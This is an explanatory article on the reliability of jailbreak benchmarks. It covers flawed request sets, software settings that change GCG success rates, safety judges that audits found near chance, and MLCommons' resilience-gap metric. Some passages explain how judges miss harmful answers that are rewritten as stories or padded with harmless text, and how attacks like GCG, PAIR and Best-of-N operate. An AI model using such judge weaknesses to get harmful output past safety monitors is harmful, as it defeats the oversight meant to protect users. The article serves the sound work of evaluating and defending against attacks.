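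Some of the requests are also doubtful tests of an attack, because developers may allow their models to answer them. AdvBench, for example, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that newer models answered some of JailbreakBench's requests without any attack, possibly because current safety policies no longer forbid them. Such answers are counted as successes for an attack even though it did not cause them.

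Public requests can also leak into training. Mazeika and colleagues' own defence, R2D2, trained a model against GCG, an attack that tries to make the model begin its reply with the agreeable opening supplied with each request. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks with the same aim but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on those openings. Testing R2D2 only against attacks that aim for those openings would make it look stronger than it is.

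Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small datasets. Attacks on language models take a lot of computation, and fifty requests are enough to show that an attack works almost every time, though too few to rank two attacks whose success rates differ by a few percentage points.

### Differences in the software

Beyer and colleagues next measured how much apparently minor settings matter by running GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on the same 100 HarmBench requests and changing one or two settings at a time. The chat template in the table is the set of hidden markers that tells a model where each message begins and ends. A system message is the developer's standing instruction to the model.

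| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's template, strict filter for impossible prompts | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template, same filter | 85% |
| Meta's template, the usual GCG filter | 78% |
| Meta's template, strict filter but unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Meta's template, strict filter, model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message, strict filter | 47% |

With 100 requests, the margin of error on a rate of 77% is about eight points, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but it can't plausibly explain the 30-point drop without the system message.

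A more obscure mistake, leaving out a space, had a similar effect. Llama 2 begins each answer with a space, which the attack has to include in the opening it aims for. After 250 steps, GCG succeeded on 91% of requests with the space and 63% without it. Leaving it out causes no error message, and the space doesn't show when researchers read the answers.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), from some of the same researchers, is a toolkit designed to correct such problems. It contains twelve attacks, and a companion package has thirteen judges. Its corrections to token handling raised attack success by up to 28%.

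Another correction removes attacks that no user could carry out. GCG searches directly over tokens, so it may find a sequence that no typed message would produce, for example because two neighbouring tokens would merge into one when typed. Older tools check only the added characters, while AdversariaLLM checks the whole conversation. Over 3,000 runs of GCG, it rejected 56.4% of the candidate prompts, compared with 54.7% for an older tool. The average difference is small, but AdversariaLLM rejected extra candidates in 94% of the runs.

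The corrections can therefore shift a result in either direction, because targeting the right opening makes GCG stronger and excluding impossible prompts can make it look weaker. A reader who knows only that a paper used GCG on HarmBench can't tell in which direction errors in its software shifted the result.

The toolkit also corrects a fault in how common software processes prompts of different lengths together, which should give the same answers as processing them one by one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard software reproduced the first 256 tokens of the one-by-one answer in 19% of cases, and AdversariaLLM did so in 71%. On Phi-3 mini, however, AdversariaLLM's answers diverged from the one-by-one answers slightly sooner than the standard software's. The paper does not report how much this fault changes success rates.

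Attacks also remain hard to compare at equal effort. With its usual settings, GCG runs the victim model 256,000 times for each request. PAIR needs up to 60 answers from the victim model and 60 from the model that writes the prompts, or about 60,000 runs if each answer is 500 tokens long. AdversariaLLM records queries, time and computation, and it separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling answers. According to its comparison of toolkits, HarmBench and StrongREJECT record none of these.

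### When the style of an answer fools the judge

A judge's verdict on harmful content should not depend on how the answer presents it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 of JailbreakBench's 300 labelled answers, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each answer as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time.

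The table shows the share of harmful answers that each of four judges missed:

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Each percentage comes from 50 answers, so the 24-point rise for HarmBench's judge is 12 more missed answers. Some attacks prompt the model to write fiction. If the answers read like the rewritten stories, HarmBench's judge would probably undercount these attacks' successes, while Llama Guard 3 would not. The two judges could then rank the same attacks differently.

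Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text before and after each answer, leaving the harmful part in place. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers at 93%, then missed every harmful one. HarmBench's judge coped with this change, but its miss rate reached 94% when they added a long enough harmless passage at the end. The researchers edited the answers themselves and did not show that an attacker could make a victim model produce such padding, though they think it likely for some models.

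Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on a much larger scale, using HarmBench's judge and StrongREJECT's small trained one to score 5.27 million answers from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT's judge gave lower success rates throughout, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap varied by up to 25% between attacks and 24% between models, so a constant adjustment wouldn't correct for it. They had no human labels for these answers, so the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate.

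### Judges against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for models' answers to attacks. The researchers tested 100 HarmBench requests on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods: GCG, a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores, PAIR, Best-of-N and asking directly. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or more as harmful.

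They tested four judges on 2,746 of these answers, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of attack and model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold between harmful and harmless did not help much.

The authors blame three differences between these answers and the ones on which developers had tested the judges. Attacks can distort a model's answers, different models write differently, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than others. These differences also interact, so an attack that is hard to judge on one model may be easier to judge on another.

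The near-chance result depends heavily on which answers people labelled. To save effort, they labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's trained judge had already marked as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the output of many attacks. If an attack produces 1,000 answers, and a judge labels 900 refusals correctly and the other 100 at random, half of which are harmful, its accuracy is 95%. Yet half of the 50 answers it marks as harmful are false alarms.

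High accuracy in one test and near-chance accuracy in another can therefore both be true of the same judge. HarmBench's judge has now been through at least five tests:

| Test | Answers | Accuracy of HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakBench* | 300, harmful or harmless | 78.3% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 of the same 300, half harmful | 83% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | two sets of attacked answers | 82% and 90% |
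| Mu | 400 answers to five attacks, refusals included | 88.3% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | answers to plain requests that another judge had flagged, half harmful | 45% and 58% on two models |

The choice of test answers also affects which judge scores best. HarmBench's judge did worse than Llama 3 70B in JailbreakBench's comparison, but it beat three other judges, including one based on GPT-4, in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*.

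Mu's results suggest that a good judge can still do better than guessing when refusals are left out. One of Mu's two datasets contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. JADES, a judge that breaks each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, was right on 95.2% of these answers, and a judge using StrongREJECT's scoring instructions was right on 93.0%. Both used a newer language model than the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used. Testing them on that paper's answers would show whether they are more accurate on the same difficult cases.

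Even in Mu's test, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. Only 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that rejected everything would be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's instructions, which Mu ran on the newer model instead of Llama 3 70B, scored 85.5%. From the figures Mu reports, that judge marked about 85 answers as successes, was wrong about 30 of them, and missed about 18 real successes. Most of these errors cancel out in the overall success rate, which comes to 26% instead of 22%, but they might not cancel out on another model or attack.

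People also disagree about some labels, so a judge is unlikely to match human labels much more closely than people match each other's. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts gave the same label to 93.4% of 700 answers, and three language models agreed with each expert on between 89% and 97%.

### What false alarms do to success rates

False alarms by the judge inflate measured success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. The usual scoring rule counts a request as broken if the judge flags any one answer, so each further attempt is another chance for a mistake to count as a success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

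The paper corrects for this by multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Training an attack on a judge's scores would more directly reward exploiting the judge's errors. The paper found no clear rise in human ratings of harm as the attacks continued searching, though the early answers had already passed the first judge.

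The correction can be too harsh when a judge flags several answers to the same request. If each flagged answer has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is a real success is 89%. Flagged answers to one request probably share some errors, so the real figure would be lower. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers before counting a request as broken. It also can't estimate how many real successes the first judge missed, because people labelled only flagged answers.

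The paper's figures for precision are inconsistent. It reports that 1,437 of the 6,642 answers were harmful, which is 22%, but gives the harmful share as 78%. The 22% figure fits its statement that low ratings were more common than high ones. If 22% is right, nearly four in five of the answers that the first judge flagged were false alarms.

#### Two datasets as remedies

The authors offer two datasets to improve matters. ReliableBench keeps the 41 of the 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. This raises their average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Using it would make comparisons somewhat less noisy, but the judges would still be wrong about 30% of the time on hard cases. Dropping the requests that are hardest to judge also changes what the benchmark measures, because a model could be weak on those kinds of harm.

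JudgeStressTest, which is meant for testing judges rather than victim models, contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges agreed with people. The authors left out each judge in turn to check whether the answers that were difficult for the others were also difficult for it. Three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the others were wrong, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

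Judges therefore tend to make the same mistakes. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges, which can expose disagreement, but agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right. They also recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, *AdversariaLLM* and the paper by Beyer and colleagues are not fully independent of one another, since Leo Schwinn is an author of all three. Eiras and colleagues, who worked at Dynamo AI, reached a compatible conclusion by a different method.

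### A laboratory's comparison

AI companies have large private test sets, but they also report results on public ones so that outsiders can compare them. OpenAI did this in a 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, a training method it used for its o1 model. OpenAI tested o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, using an automatic judge, and had people check the results.

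Beyer and colleagues reanalysed the published figures, reading some of the numbers off a chart:

| Share of 313 requests handled safely | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 8.6 points | 0.4% |
| Human check | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 38% |

o1 was clearly safer according to the automatic judge's labels, but there was no reliable difference according to the human check. The judge marked too many answers from both models as harmful, and it made this mistake more often with Claude's. The comparison was therefore unfair even though both models faced the same requests and the same judge. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's broader conclusions still hold because the company also had results from larger internal datasets.

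Some laboratory results come from tests outside these benchmarks. Anthropic's prompt-injection tests of Claude Opus 5, for example, included attacks collected in a competition. A reader can't convert a success rate on those attacks into one on StrongREJECT, because the two tests give the attacker different goals.

### One pipeline and one judge

The most complete attempt at a shared standard so far is the one Maple and colleagues produced in October 2026 for MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation with contributors from companies and universities. It has a fixed set of 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and reports results for eleven attacks. The first round covered eight open models, chosen mainly by number of downloads. The organisers keep the attack prompts private so that developers can't train against them.

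The judge is a group of language models that follows a written standard. It rates separately whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether the answer gives real help with the act. An answer that condemns a crime can therefore still count as harmful if it explains how to commit the crime.

Maple and colleagues test each model on the plain requests and on the attacked versions, then subtract:

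resilience gap = share of safe answers before the attack − share of safe answers under attack

On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers. Maple and colleagues suggest that these three may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may have refused because they recognised the attack. Errors by the judge could also explain the result.

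Subtracting one rate from the other doesn't cancel the judge's errors. If the judge catches a share TPR of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of safe ones, and both shares stay the same under attack, then

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If an attack raises the true unsafe rate from 10% to 20%, the measured rate rises from 18% to 26%, a gap of 8 points instead of 10. Every model's gap shrinks in the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. But if the judge makes no false alarms on the attacked answers, the measured rate is 18% both times and the gap disappears. The human audits suggest that attacks do change judges' error rates, and by different amounts for different models.

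A shared dataset is therefore not enough to make results comparable. A shared judge is not enough either, unless its errors are small or similar for all the attacks or models being compared. Large differences can still be informative. If one attack succeeds on 90% of a set of requests and another on 10%, only a very poor judge could reverse their order. But a new attack or model usually differs from its rivals by much less, and the judge's errors can easily be as large as that difference.

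Maple and colleagues found that their judge too often marked safe answers as unsafe, and its error rate is still above their target. They also could not reproduce some of the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks, partly because those papers defined success differently. They publish one overall gap for each model but withhold its results for particular kinds of harm, because they can't yet give a margin of error that accounts for the judge's mistakes.
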